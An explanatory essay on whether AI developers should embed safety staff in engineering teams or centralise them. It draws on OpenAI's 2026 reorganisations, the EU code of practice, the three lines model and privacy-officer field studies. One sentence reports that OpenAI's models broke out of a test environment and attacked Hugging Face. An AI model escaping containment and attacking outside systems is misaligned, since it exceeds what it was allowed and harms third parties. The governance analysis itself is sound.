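# Where safety responsibility should sit in AI developers: embedded in engineering teams or in a central risk function

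## What it means to embed safety work or to centralise it

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to find out how those models could cause serious harm and to make that harm less likely. A company can embed these people in the teams that build the models, put them in a central unit with its own managers, or do both. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), critics thought the teams would lose independence and argued that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

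Chen was talking about when safety staff become involved, and the critics about what those staff can do once they are involved, so a company could satisfy both or neither.

### Four meanings of responsibility

It is not always clear who is responsible for managing risk at AI companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists the researchers and engineers, the legal and compliance department, and the governance team as candidates. The answer is unclear partly because "responsibility" covers four different jobs.

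Safety responsibility includes four jobs. The first is the safety work itself, which means writing the tests, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and building the monitoring. The second is owning the risk, which means managing it from day to day and answering for it if the model causes harm. The third is deciding whether to release the model, and to whom. The fourth is checking whether the people who made that decision had sound evidence and followed the company's own rules.

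Responsibility for safety covers several jobs, and a developer can centralise one without moving the others. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen. A biologist on the model team runs the tests. The head of research is accountable for the risk because her teams created it. The chief executive hears from both and approves the release. Six months later, an auditor who reports to the board finds that the chief executive saw a summary that omitted the worst test result. Each of the four was responsible for safety in a different way, and moving the biologist to a central unit would have centralised only the testing.

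The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) separates the jobs in a similar way. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow this voluntary code to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four responsibilities and suggests a holder for each:

- oversight, for a committee of the board or another independent body;
- ownership, for the executives who run research or product development;
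- support and monitoring, for an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development;
- assurance, for a chief audit executive or someone similar.

A large developer that fills the posts in this way is presumed to have met the measure. Under the code, an executive in charge of both research and safety could therefore own the risk, but could not be the person who monitors it. None of the four posts includes the release decision itself, which the code covers elsewhere by requiring developers to describe to the regulator how they decided to proceed.

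Companies split these jobs, and sometimes leave one of them unfilled. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of developers' published arrangements, recorded one company that designates owners for its risks but has identified no internal body to support and monitor how it manages them. At OpenAI, safety staff work under a research executive, while other bodies oversee safety. Three of these staff protested their dismissal in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), which they addressed to two committees and an advisory council because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety". It is harder to tell who makes release decisions. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed a model in August 2026 because of its hacking abilities and did not say who had made that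 decision.

### The main arrangements

Reporting lines and stop authority help to distinguish the arrangements. A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. Stop authority is the formal power to delay or block a release, a training run or an operation. A person's place in a product or central team determines neither. A safety engineer can spend every day with a product team while a central manager decides her promotion, and a central reviewer can report directly to the board but have no stop authority. Stop authority is also narrower than influence, since an engineer without it can still persuade her manager to delay a release by a week.

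In the simplest case, safety work is fully embedded. A safety engineer works on the team that trains the model, attends its meetings and depends on its manager for promotion. Some companies rely on volunteers instead, or as well. A privacy champion, for example, is a member of a software team who promotes privacy there, either by formal appointment or from personal conviction. She might be a developer who asks in a design meeting why the app needs the user's location, then returns to her ordinary work. She knows the product because she works on it, but her colleagues aren't obliged to listen to her.

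In a compliance-led office, lawyers or compliance staff turn legal duties into forms, reviews and records that other teams must complete. For example, an AI developer's legal department could turn the EU code into a template. The team that built each new model would explain in writing why its risks are acceptable and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, as the code requires. The lawyers would check that the file was complete but would not run the tests.

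A central technical safety team carries out safety work itself. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, was a single unit that assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks.

Many arrangements combine a central group with people in the teams. In a hub with embedded staff, a central office sets policy and represents safety or privacy at the top of the company, while trained people in the product teams do the daily work and usually answer to those teams' managers. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger recommended a similar arrangement for privacy. They wanted privacy represented in strategic discussions, and employees throughout the business who have privacy training and are regarded by their colleagues as part of the team.

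The remaining arrangement looks almost the same from outside, but the embedded staff report to the centre. An argument about OpenAI in August 2026 concerned this difference. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team and assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff within existing teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for these subjects all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper's account suggests that the staff were fully embedded, while OpenAI describes specialists who answer to a central head. Both accounts could describe the same people doing the same work in the same teams. Even in OpenAI's account, the centre was not separate from research, because the July reorganisation had put the safety teams under an executive who also ran research.

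Outsiders can also work inside a company while reporting to someone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators with employee-level access would, in principle, see what embedded staff see without depending on the company for promotion.

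### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and many other large organisations divide risk management using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. The first line is the operating teams, which deliver products and manage the risks that come with them. The second line is a risk function that gives the operating teams expertise and support, and also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. Schuett applied the model to a medium-sized AI research lab, where the leads of individual research projects would have the lowest level of responsibility for risk and the executive in charge of research or product would have ultimate responsibility.

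The institute's 2020 text was the reference until July 8, 2026, when a new version replaced it (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The new version kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

The 2020 text treats the model's lines as roles rather than separate units, so one team, or even one person, may hold both operating and risk roles. The model is therefore not an argument for a large central department. The text also describes the risk function as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A chief risk officer may report directly to the board and still be part of management, because supporting and challenging the operating teams is management work.

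Only internal audit is fully independent. Under the 2020 text, the board hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head of audit without management present. Auditors have access to whatever people, data and resources they need. They take no part in management's decisions and do not vouch for any activity they run or have recently run. They still have to talk to the people they audit, and the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) repeats that independence does not mean complete isolation. But because auditors cannot take management decisions, they have no authority to stop a model they think is unsafe. They can tell the board, and it is then up to the board to act.

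*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that auditors examine three layers: the model's behaviour, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the governance processes that authorise and constrain its use. Auditing the governance processes comes closest to checking a release decision. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, says auditors could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, but warns that senior management can capture them too.

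The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But when Schuett looked in 2022 for high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, he found none. There was some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey in Germany in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, perceived risk is a weak measure, and the sample of 37 chief audit executives was small.

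### Why privacy is the main comparison

AI developers have had safety teams for only a few years, and outsiders see little of how those teams work. Privacy offers a longer record for comparison, since firms have had decades to try both embedded and central arrangements. The harm from a privacy failure, like the harm from an unsafe model, falls largely on people outside the firm who had no say in the design. Engineers make the decisive choices, such as what data a product collects and how long it keeps them, often well before a lawyer reviews the product.

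Privacy officers have also faced the problem that divided Chen from OpenAI's critics. Mulligan and Bamberger drew on almost one hundred interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals in five countries. They concluded that daily privacy work needs "trusted insider status, not independence", along with early access to projects. One interviewee told them that "you can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". Mulligan and Bamberger also wanted privacy represented in contentious strategic arguments at the top, but saw that a privacy office that took part could lose the business units' trust. This warning comes mainly from their research in US federal agencies, where the politics differ from those of a software company, and it reflects what privacy officers said about their own work.

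The comparison with privacy has limits, because privacy reviewers can often check a product against established law and AI safety reviewers have much less to check against. The EU code's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, acknowledge that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge" and that for some risks scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. A reviewer outside the team therefore has to judge the evidence herself. The expertise gap, the difference between what she knows about a system and what she would need to know to judge its risks, is probably wider than it is in privacy, which favours embedding.

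The size of the possible harm supports the opposite conclusion. A leak of customer records can do lasting damage, but the firm can usually stop the leak and pay compensation. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no comparable repair would be possible, so an error rate that a privacy office could accept might be intolerable. Harm can also begin before any release. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, TNW reported. A veto over the launch would have come too late, so the authority to stop work has to cover training runs and internal operations as well.

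Schuett was generally cautious about evidence from other industries, because AI companies concentrate on research and their technology has far broader uses than an ordinary product. Privacy studies can still show how people behave under each arrangement, including whom product teams trust, who hears about a design early and whose objections are considered. They are a poor guide to how far to accept the drawbacks of independence when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

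### Three tests

Three questions matter for any arrangement. Does it lead to capture, where reviewers come to serve the interests of the people they review? Do the reviewers know enough to find the problems? Can they change a release decision, either through stop authority or by persuading whoever holds it? An arrangement can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, an auditor who answers to the board has little reason to please the product team but may not understand the team's test results.

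The evidence includes field studies and interviews with privacy and responsible-AI staff, regulators' records of privacy programmes they imposed, statistical studies and experiments on independent reviewers, and investigations of accidents in spaceflight, oil and aviation. The most direct evidence is AI developers' own rules, reorganisations and release decisions, though much of it comes from the companies themselves or from press reports.

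## Theoretical arguments about capture, knowledge and authority

Economists, management researchers and sociologists debated capture, knowledge and authority long before AI developers had safety teams. Embedding safety staff in engineering teams gives them valuable inside knowledge, but their pay and loyalties may compromise their judgement. Research on the sociology of compliance gives reasons to doubt formal structures of either kind, embedded or central.

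### Capture through incentives

Suppose one manager sets the pay of an engineer who has to ship a model quickly and also make it safe. The manager can see whether the model shipped on time but can't easily see how safe it is, because serious failures are rare and may appear months later. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled jobs of this kind in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics expect will lead teachers to spend more time on what the tests measure and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

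In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides her attention between two tasks. Each extra hour costs her more than the last, whichever task she spends it on. She therefore puts the next hour into the task with the larger bonus, and works on both only if the bonuses are equal:

α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

Here α is the bonus rate for each task, t is the time the worker gives it, and C′ is the cost to her of one more hour. If nobody can measure safety, its bonus is zero, and any positive bonus for speed moves all her effort to speed. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so the worker still does some work and divides that time as the employer asks.

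In a less extreme version, speed and safety compete only partly for the engineer's attention. The best bonus for speed then depends on B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more speed and a little more safety, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much safety effort each extra unit of speed effort displaces. If safety is valuable enough, the expression is negative and the employer should in principle penalise speed. But if safety work makes engineers faster, perhaps because good tests also catch ordinary bugs, the ratio is negative and a bonus for speed also increases safety.

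An employer can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should get the easily measured tasks and strong bonuses, and another should get the remaining tasks and weaker bonuses. *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015) describes a related change that an insurer made during the research, which covered financial firms in London. The risk managers' bonuses had depended partly on the company's results, and a new chief risk officer based them entirely on personal performance instead. One senior employee objected that a risk manager who challenges a bad proposal improves the company's results and should share in them.

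An employer that can neither measure the work nor split it can instead restrict what people do. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this problem. For example, an AI developer could forbid anyone to release a model before certain tests are complete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is weak where it assumes that an employer can group tasks as it likes. They concede that maintaining quality and producing output "cannot always be separated". An engineer who chooses training data, for example, affects both the schedule and the AI model's safety with the same decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that moving a task to someone else leaves the employer's information unchanged, which is doubtful if the new person cannot see the problem. Their economic model supports separate pay more directly than it supports a separate team.

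### Going native

Even with separate pay and no thought of promotion, an embedded expert who works beside the same people every day may come to see a project as they do. Kaplan and Mikes (2012) warn in *Managing Risks* that embedded risk managers can "go native", aligning themselves with the business unit's leaders and becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners".

Kaplan and Mikes's example of embedding is JP Morgan Private Bank, which in 2007 put risk managers alongside its portfolio managers. The risk managers reported both to line executives and to a central risk function. One of them, Gregoriy Zhikarev, described portfolio managers who brought him three trades that all added to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, they had not wanted that, and he could sit down with them and redesign the trades. Working alongside them let him hear about trades early and change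 them by persuasion. Kaplan and Mikes make the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, responsible for stopping embedded risk managers from siding with the managers they are supposed to check.

At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a board of independent technical experts from outside the project challenges the engineers' designs and decides how much money and time each part of the project must hold in reserve. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, and an entirely new component 50% to 75%. JPL has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover the reserve, so the board's decisions can stop a project even though the board meets only once or twice a year.

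Kaplan and Mikes think this schedule suits JPL because its risks come largely from known laws of nature and change slowly. An investment bank's risks can change with a single deal, so it needs risk staff working alongside its business teams. Like JPL, AI developers run long, expensive projects at the edge of what is technically possible. But their risks can also change quickly, as a bank's can, because a model can gain new abilities between the meetings of a twice-yearly board.

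The evidence that embedded experts "go native", or become loyal to the teams they work in, is thin. Kaplan and Mikes's article draws on ten years of field research, but it does not count cases or separate loyalty from ordinary career incentives. The editors of Harvard Business Review noted that JP Morgan revealed significant trading losses at one of its units after the article went to press, but the losses alone do not show that any risk manager had gone native. Zhikarev's account suggests that a team can instead come to share the expert's outlook.

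### What insiders know and outsiders hear

People close to the work also know more about its risks. Kaplan and Mikes observe that in a complex company no single staff group knows enough to manage operational risks across every function. Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, therefore had a small central risk group that collected what employees knew. Its chief risk officer ran dozens of workshops a year, where employees from all levels voted anonymously on the likelihood and impact of each risk and the strength of existing controls.

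Even senior outsiders depend on what insiders tell them. Zhivitskaya found that the directors who oversee risk at financial firms get almost all their information from inside the firm. One told her that "you're always less well-informed than the management". An investment bank she observed wanted its central risk managers to spend time on the trading floor every week, but most of her interviewees said they did not always manage it. Interviewees in the magazine Enterprise Risk (2020) described a knowledge gap between operating teams and the risk function, which made it harder to keep the function independent.

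An AI developer would face the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves oddly in one training run. A central reviewer will hear about it only if the engineer thinks it matters and writes it down, and her manager keeps it in the summary. The reviewer may not know enough to ask about it.

Insiders can still miss things that an outsider would notice. Kaplan and Mikes describe teams that grow overconfident, suppress objections once a plan has support, and learn to treat early warnings as false alarms. Many of JPL's engineers had never failed at school or work, and the review board made them think about how their designs could fail.

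Insiders may also keep quiet about what they know. Hydro One gave managers a reason to speak up by directing investment mainly to projects that reduced risk. Managers who wanted funding had to explain the risk and defend their proposals to colleagues and top executives. Technology can also help. According to *Unpicking the three lines*, by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, many compliance checks now run automatically alongside the operating team's work. A central safety unit that could read test logs directly would depend less on summaries, though it would still need people who understood the logs.

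### Symbolic compliance

A company can also set up a safety structure that satisfies a regulator and changes little else. In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) presents a theory of how this happens, based on US employment discrimination law. In her account, the law forbids discrimination without saying exactly what an employer must do, and lawyers and personnel specialists tell employers what it requires. Employers then create policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices, which spread from one organisation to the next. Managers fit the legal duties around their existing goals. When an employee sues, the employer points to its procedures, and the judge accepts them as evidence that it complied. Employers thus help define the law that should constrain them, a process known as legal endogeneity.

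Court records support the last step. *When organizations rule* (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Deference was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when judges had to rule on features of the organisation that nobody could observe. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) found that employers did much better when judges relied uncritically on the presence of these structures.

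The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, reviewing the book, highlighted three conditions that Edelman links to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules. Krawiec thought they fitted financial regulation especially well. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) applies the theory to privacy. These conditions also fit AI safety, where a regulator can read an organisation chart far more easily than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Either a central risk function or a safety champion in every product team could be a form of symbolic compliance.

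Court rulings are a poor guide to how much discrimination took place, because they reflect what judges accept. Employers with grievance procedures may win more often partly because some of them treat employees better. A structure that begins as a symbol might also have real effects once people start to use it. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research.

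### The dispute over the three lines model

The three lines model tries to prevent capture by separating the people who own a risk from the people who challenge them. Its defenders argue that someone who gains from a deal will tend to play down its risks, so someone with different goals and a different reporting line should question it. The board then hears about the same risk from several perspectives. The IIA adds that the model can clarify who is responsible for what, and gives people a framework for discussing those responsibilities when they disagree. *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argues that the model's foundations are sound and that firms get poor results because they adopt it half-heartedly.

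In *Three Lines of Defence*, Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) describe the model's effectiveness as untested and ask whether it creates a false sense of security. They also report the argument that spreading responsibility for risk reduces accountability. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission was harsher about banks, finding that "responsibilities have been blurred, accountability diluted" (quoted in Zhivitskaya's thesis). It also found that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively.

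Zhivitskaya's own research found that the boundaries between the lines are unclear. PwC's version of the model put human resources in the first line, while KPMG's put it in the second. None of the first-line employees she talked to called themselves "the first line", and many did not know what the phrase meant. Risk managers and auditors also reported to board committees, but every unit ultimately reported to the chief executive. She also raises the possibility that putting several people in charge may leave nobody really in charge.

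A central risk function might make the first line less careful. A trader who expects the risk function to catch mistakes has less reason to look for them, and a product manager at an AI developer might regard safety as settled once a central unit has approved the model. One director told Zhivitskaya that he objected to the lines-of-defence model when "the responsibility for the risk gets taken away from the business". He was worried about what could happen, and neither he nor Zhivitskaya measured whether operating teams had become less careful.

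The financial crisis cannot settle the dispute. Some firms that used the model failed, but nobody knows how they would have done without it. The model later became so common that few firms were left for comparison. Zhivitskaya cites a 2012 EY survey in which 83% of asset managers had formalised their three lines. Defenders of the model could also blame any failure on half-hearted adoption, which is hard to disprove unless they say in advance what full adoption requires. Some banks have tried to strengthen the first line by embedding risk controllers in it. The trade-press report *The three lines of defence: a Sisyphean labour?* found that dealers considered this costly and thought it had left the first line top-heavy.

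### When extra checks weaken each other

Scott Sagan made a more general argument about adding checks in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

- Common-mode error: one fault can defeat every check at once. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but each additional engine is also one more that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Each additional guard could likewise be working for the attackers.
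- Social shirking: people make less effort when they believe that someone else will do the job.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take greater risks.

An embedded team and a central unit at an AI developer might both rely on the same faulty test, in which case the second approval would add no information. Each might also check less carefully because the other is checking too.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system that kept adding guards. Common-mode error made security decline, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a decline, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation took these mechanisms from Sagan, so it could show their effects if they were present, but not how strong they are in practice.

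Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the value of extra guards depends heavily on how much each one weakens the others. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. When Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force never collapsed. With a reduction of 5%, the force became almost completely effective as it grew. Bunn also pointed out that extra guards can make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to lose may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster.

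Bunn thought that theory alone could not show which curve was right, but that tests with mock attackers could provide some data. An AI developer could run a similar test by planting known flaws in a model or its safety documents and counting how many each group of reviewers finds.

### An illustrative example with 100 flaws

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 serious flaws. Embedded staff find 80 of them because they know the system well, but their managers agree to fix only half, so 40 get fixed. A central unit working alone finds 40 and has the authority to get 90% of those fixed, so 36 get fixed. Both arrangements leave roughly 60 flaws unfixed, mainly because the embedded staff lack authority and the central unit lacks knowledge of the system.

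Now suppose the embedded staff can pass their 40 unresolved flaws to a central body, which gets 90% of them fixed. That adds 36 fixes to the original 40, for a total of 76. If the embedded staff report a share r of the unresolved flaws, the total is 40 + 36r.

| Arrangement | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff alone | 80 | 40 |
| Central unit alone | 40 | 36 |
| Embedded staff report every unresolved flaw | 80 | 76 |
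| Embedded staff report half of them | 80 | 58 |
| Embedded staff report none of them | 80 | 40 |

The gain depends entirely on staff reporting flaws that their managers have already declined to fix. If staff stop reporting what their managers dislike, these flaws will be the first to go unreported. They may also be the worst ones, since a flaw that would delay a release by three months is less welcome to managers than one that takes an afternoon to fix. The table does not reflect this because it counts every flaw equally.

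A central body can protect itself by also looking for flaws. Suppose it independently finds 40% of all flaws, including 40% of those that the embedded staff missed or kept quiet about. The total would then be about 62 even with no reporting. By Sagan's common-mode argument, much of that protection would disappear if the central body relied on the embedded team's own tests and summaries.

The total also depends on the central body's authority. If the body could only advise, and got half of the reported flaws fixed, the total would be 60 with full reporting.

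Embedded staff would have to shirk severely to cancel the benefit of combining the two groups. If they found only 60 flaws, but still reported every unresolved one to a central body that got 90% of those fixed, the total fixed would be 57. The combination would do no better than embedded staff alone only if they found 42 or fewer.

Field studies and interviews can show whether embedded staff hear about problems that central staff miss, and what happens when they report them. Statistical studies and experiments can test whether independence changes what reviewers find or are willing to report. Accident investigators can trace a known problem to the point where someone stopped passing it on, but they study cases that ended badly, so they probably overstate how often reporting fails. Regulators' records can show whether a required office did any real work, and AI developers' release decisions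 give some idea of how often a central body gets its way. The total of 100 flaws is the hardest number to estimate, because a company can't count the flaws that everybody missed unless it planted them itself.

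## Field studies of privacy officers and product teams

Researchers can't count the privacy problems that every reviewer at a company missed, but they can study who hears about a planned product, how early they hear and what they do next. Two groups of field studies did this and reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Mulligan and Bamberger, both professors at Berkeley, interviewed senior privacy officers and described companies where a powerful officer worked with trained staff in the business units. Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers and spent time with privacy teams, and described offices that produced a lot of paperwork and had little effect on products.

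### Interviews with leading privacy officers

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of seven US companies. Few gave privacy any attention, and some ignored their own policies. A middle manager told Smith that top executives rarely asked about the privacy implications of new uses of data. The managers who did worry usually didn't know the right answer, so "we just try something". According to Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013), Smith's was the only sustained study of how companies managed privacy until the pair began their own.

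They published their first results in 2011 in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, based on interviews with chief privacy officers whose peers regarded them as leaders. These officers worked at nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. The researchers then extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They had done more than 60 interviews by 2013 and more than 100 by 2015, when they published the five-country results as the book *Privacy on the Ground*.

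Bamberger and Mulligan chose their interview subjects by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates and journalists which privacy officers led the field. They wanted to find the practices that other firms copy, and they warned that the officers' answers would not generalise to firms at large. Almost all the officers worked for big corporations. The interviews, mostly in person, lasted 90 to 135 minutes. The officers explained how their company defined privacy, how it put that definition into practice, and which people and pressures had shaped it. The researchers also read organisation charts, process documents and training materials, and talked to managers and engineers who carried out the policies.

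The US officers held a job that had not existed a decade earlier. Many were in senior management and could take a concern to the board. Their superiors deferred to them because few others in the company knew what good privacy practice required. One officer's bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to work out what that meant. The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, including regulators, advocates and privacy officers at other firms.

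The privacy officers' own departments were small. One officer had 20 people who worked only on privacy and directed 300 more in the business units. Another had 30 or 40 full-time staff and 400 part-time. Junior staff in the units spotted possible problems and passed them to specialists, while more senior staff wrote their unit's policies with the central office. Every US officer thought that trained people inside the units were essential for catching problems while a product was still being designed.

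In some companies, each unit's privacy lead reported to the chief privacy officer. In others, the specialists reported to different executives, and some companies had both arrangements. The officers valued embedded staff in all of these cases, so the interviews cannot show which reporting line works best.

Business unit executives were accountable for privacy in their units. One officer described the privacy team's job as "enabling the compliance of the business", and would send in auditors after hearing something bad. This division of duties is close to the three lines model. Some companies also put privacy warnings into the system they already used to track cost and production problems, where product managers were likely to see them.

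The small group of leading German firms looked much like the US ones, which surprised the researchers because German privacy law is far stricter. German officers disagreed more than their US counterparts about where to put the work. Some spread it through the business for the same reasons as the US officers. Others believed the law gave them a central, advisory role, although they saw drawbacks in working apart from the business.

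In an interview about the book, the researchers told the legal scholar Daniel Solove that leading firms in the other three countries were different. In France, regulators had traditionally decided what privacy meant, and privacy leads were fairly junior and had little say in interpreting it. Privacy leads in the UK also came from lower levels of management. Spanish officers concentrated on compliance and government relations and had much less contact with business units. French and Spanish firms in particular tended to describe privacy as a matter of ticking boxes, though leading firms in all three countries were moving towards the German and US practices.

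### Why some privacy officers had more power

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the power of US privacy officers partly to vague law. If a statute lists the notices that a company must give, the company can hire someone fairly junior to draft them. But when a regulator can act against any practice it considers unfair, following a list is not enough, and the company needs someone who can predict what regulators and customers will object to. Executives have reason to listen to that person.

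Vague privacy law needed enforcement to have much effect. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, used its broad power over "unfair and deceptive" practices to become an active privacy regulator. It held public workshops where advocates could challenge companies, and investigated some of the advocates' complaints. Forty-five states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked, so lapses that might have gone unnoticed became news. A growing professional association let privacy officers share methods and cite other companies' programmes when asking their own for money.

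German officers had a different ally in works councils, which represent employees and took a close interest in personal data because they have a legal say in how employers monitor staff. The memory of how the Nazi state had used personal records also gave privacy a moral weight beyond compliance. German law had long required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, and that requirement had not changed when the officers began to gain staff and authority. The interviews suggested that these gains were a response to bad publicity, penalties and data breaches. Mulligan and Bamberger concluded that a law requiring companies to have a chief privacy officer was unlikely, by itself, to spread trained staff through the business.

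This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The five countries differ in many ways besides their privacy laws, and the study covered a few leading firms in each. In the United States, the regulator became active in roughly the same years that the breach laws, the press coverage and the new professional association arrived, so the interviews cannot separate their effects. Much of the evidence also comes from privacy officers' own accounts of why their role had become important.

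Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance makes nearly the opposite prediction about vague law. In both accounts, professionals inside the company decide what an unclear law requires. Bamberger and Mulligan found privacy officers who used this freedom to go beyond the law and meet customers' expectations. Waldman, who applied Edelman's theory to privacy, argued that professionals more often use it to protect the company from lawsuits and investigations. If AI safety rules stay vague, a developer's safety staff will have the same freedom, and the two theories predict different uses of it.

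### Insiders below, an independent officer above

The claim that daily privacy work needs trusted insiders came partly from experience with privacy impact assessments, which review how a planned system will use personal data and what harm it could do. An interviewee in Mulligan and Bamberger's research on US federal agencies explained that an assessment goes through several rounds. The privacy specialist has to work directly with the lawyers, programme managers and technical staff while the project takes shape. A specialist who sees only the finished design may still find the problem, but by then fixing it could mean rebuilding half the system.

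The senior officer's position is different. The researchers told Solove that they valued "empowered, independent" privacy officers. These officers bring the concerns of regulators, advocates and customers into the company's decisions, and executives listen because they need someone to interpret the outside world. In a post for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the researchers wrote that the most influential officers reported to senior management or the board. These officers could also decide for themselves what privacy required of the firm.

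One officer in the German interviews described a disagreement among the company's directors over whose data to cover in new rules for moving personal data between countries. The law required protection only for European data, and some directors thought that going further would hurt the business. The chief executive asked how they would explain to a customer in Africa why the company took his data less seriously. The officer remembered this as the first time the company had really discussed privacy as a question of values, and a privacy specialist on a product team could hardly have started that discussion.

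Bamberger and Mulligan open their book with the case of Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it went to a secret US court to fight the National Security Agency's demands for customer data. The law had not changed in between, they say, but Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and money and had set up a human rights programme. Yahoo's leaders had also faced lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing, which might have changed their minds even without the privacy staff.

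An AI developer with a comparable structure would put safety specialists on its model teams and have a senior safety officer with access to the board. The specialists would fix what they could through persuasion. The officer would handle disputes in which the specialists might lose their colleagues' goodwill, such as whether to give up a profitable product. Privacy officers considered this kind of arrangement the best, but most of the evidence that it worked comes from their own accounts.

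### What engineers remembered

For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed people who build products, because privacy officers do not. Over sixteen months in 2016 and 2017, he talked to nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, and he based the article on those who had worked at high-tech companies. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms. He found about a third of his interviewees through referrals and approached some at conferences. Nearly all of them asked for some anonymity. Like Bamberger and Mulligan, he did not claim that his sample was representative.

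Most of the engineers had a narrow idea of privacy. Some thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data, and others thought it meant encryption. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work. One senior engineer in Silicon Valley had made all the privacy decisions on his projects himself, though he was sure there was someone "on paper" he should have consulted.

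Privacy also had to compete with other work. At one New York company, a privacy problem went into the engineers' queue, where speed and functionality came first. A programmer who had worked at start-ups and larger firms said that privacy was one of a thousand things to do and wasn't essential to success, "so it didn't get done". An engineer who had become a product manager worried that adding people to the design process would derail it and that the team would be blamed for missing its goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this when a company can easily see whether a team has met its deadline but not whether it has protected users.

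Lawyers often waited for engineers to come to them. Several in-house lawyers said engineers were always welcome to ask them questions, but an engineer with no privacy training may not know there is anything to ask about. One outside lawyer dealt mainly with the client's privacy officer and general counsel and said that "no one wants me talking to an engineer". He relied on the privacy officer to explain the engineer's work, so he could judge only what the officer told him.

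Waldman's most detailed example is Google, based on several former designers' accounts of the company between 2010 and 2016. Google had set up a privacy team in 2010 after several privacy failures, and the team's representatives were supposed to join the design teams. This plan resembled one of the arrangements that Bamberger and Mulligan had found at leading firms. But the former employees said the privacy team cleared products at the end of the design process, much as the legal and marketing departments did. One engineer remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

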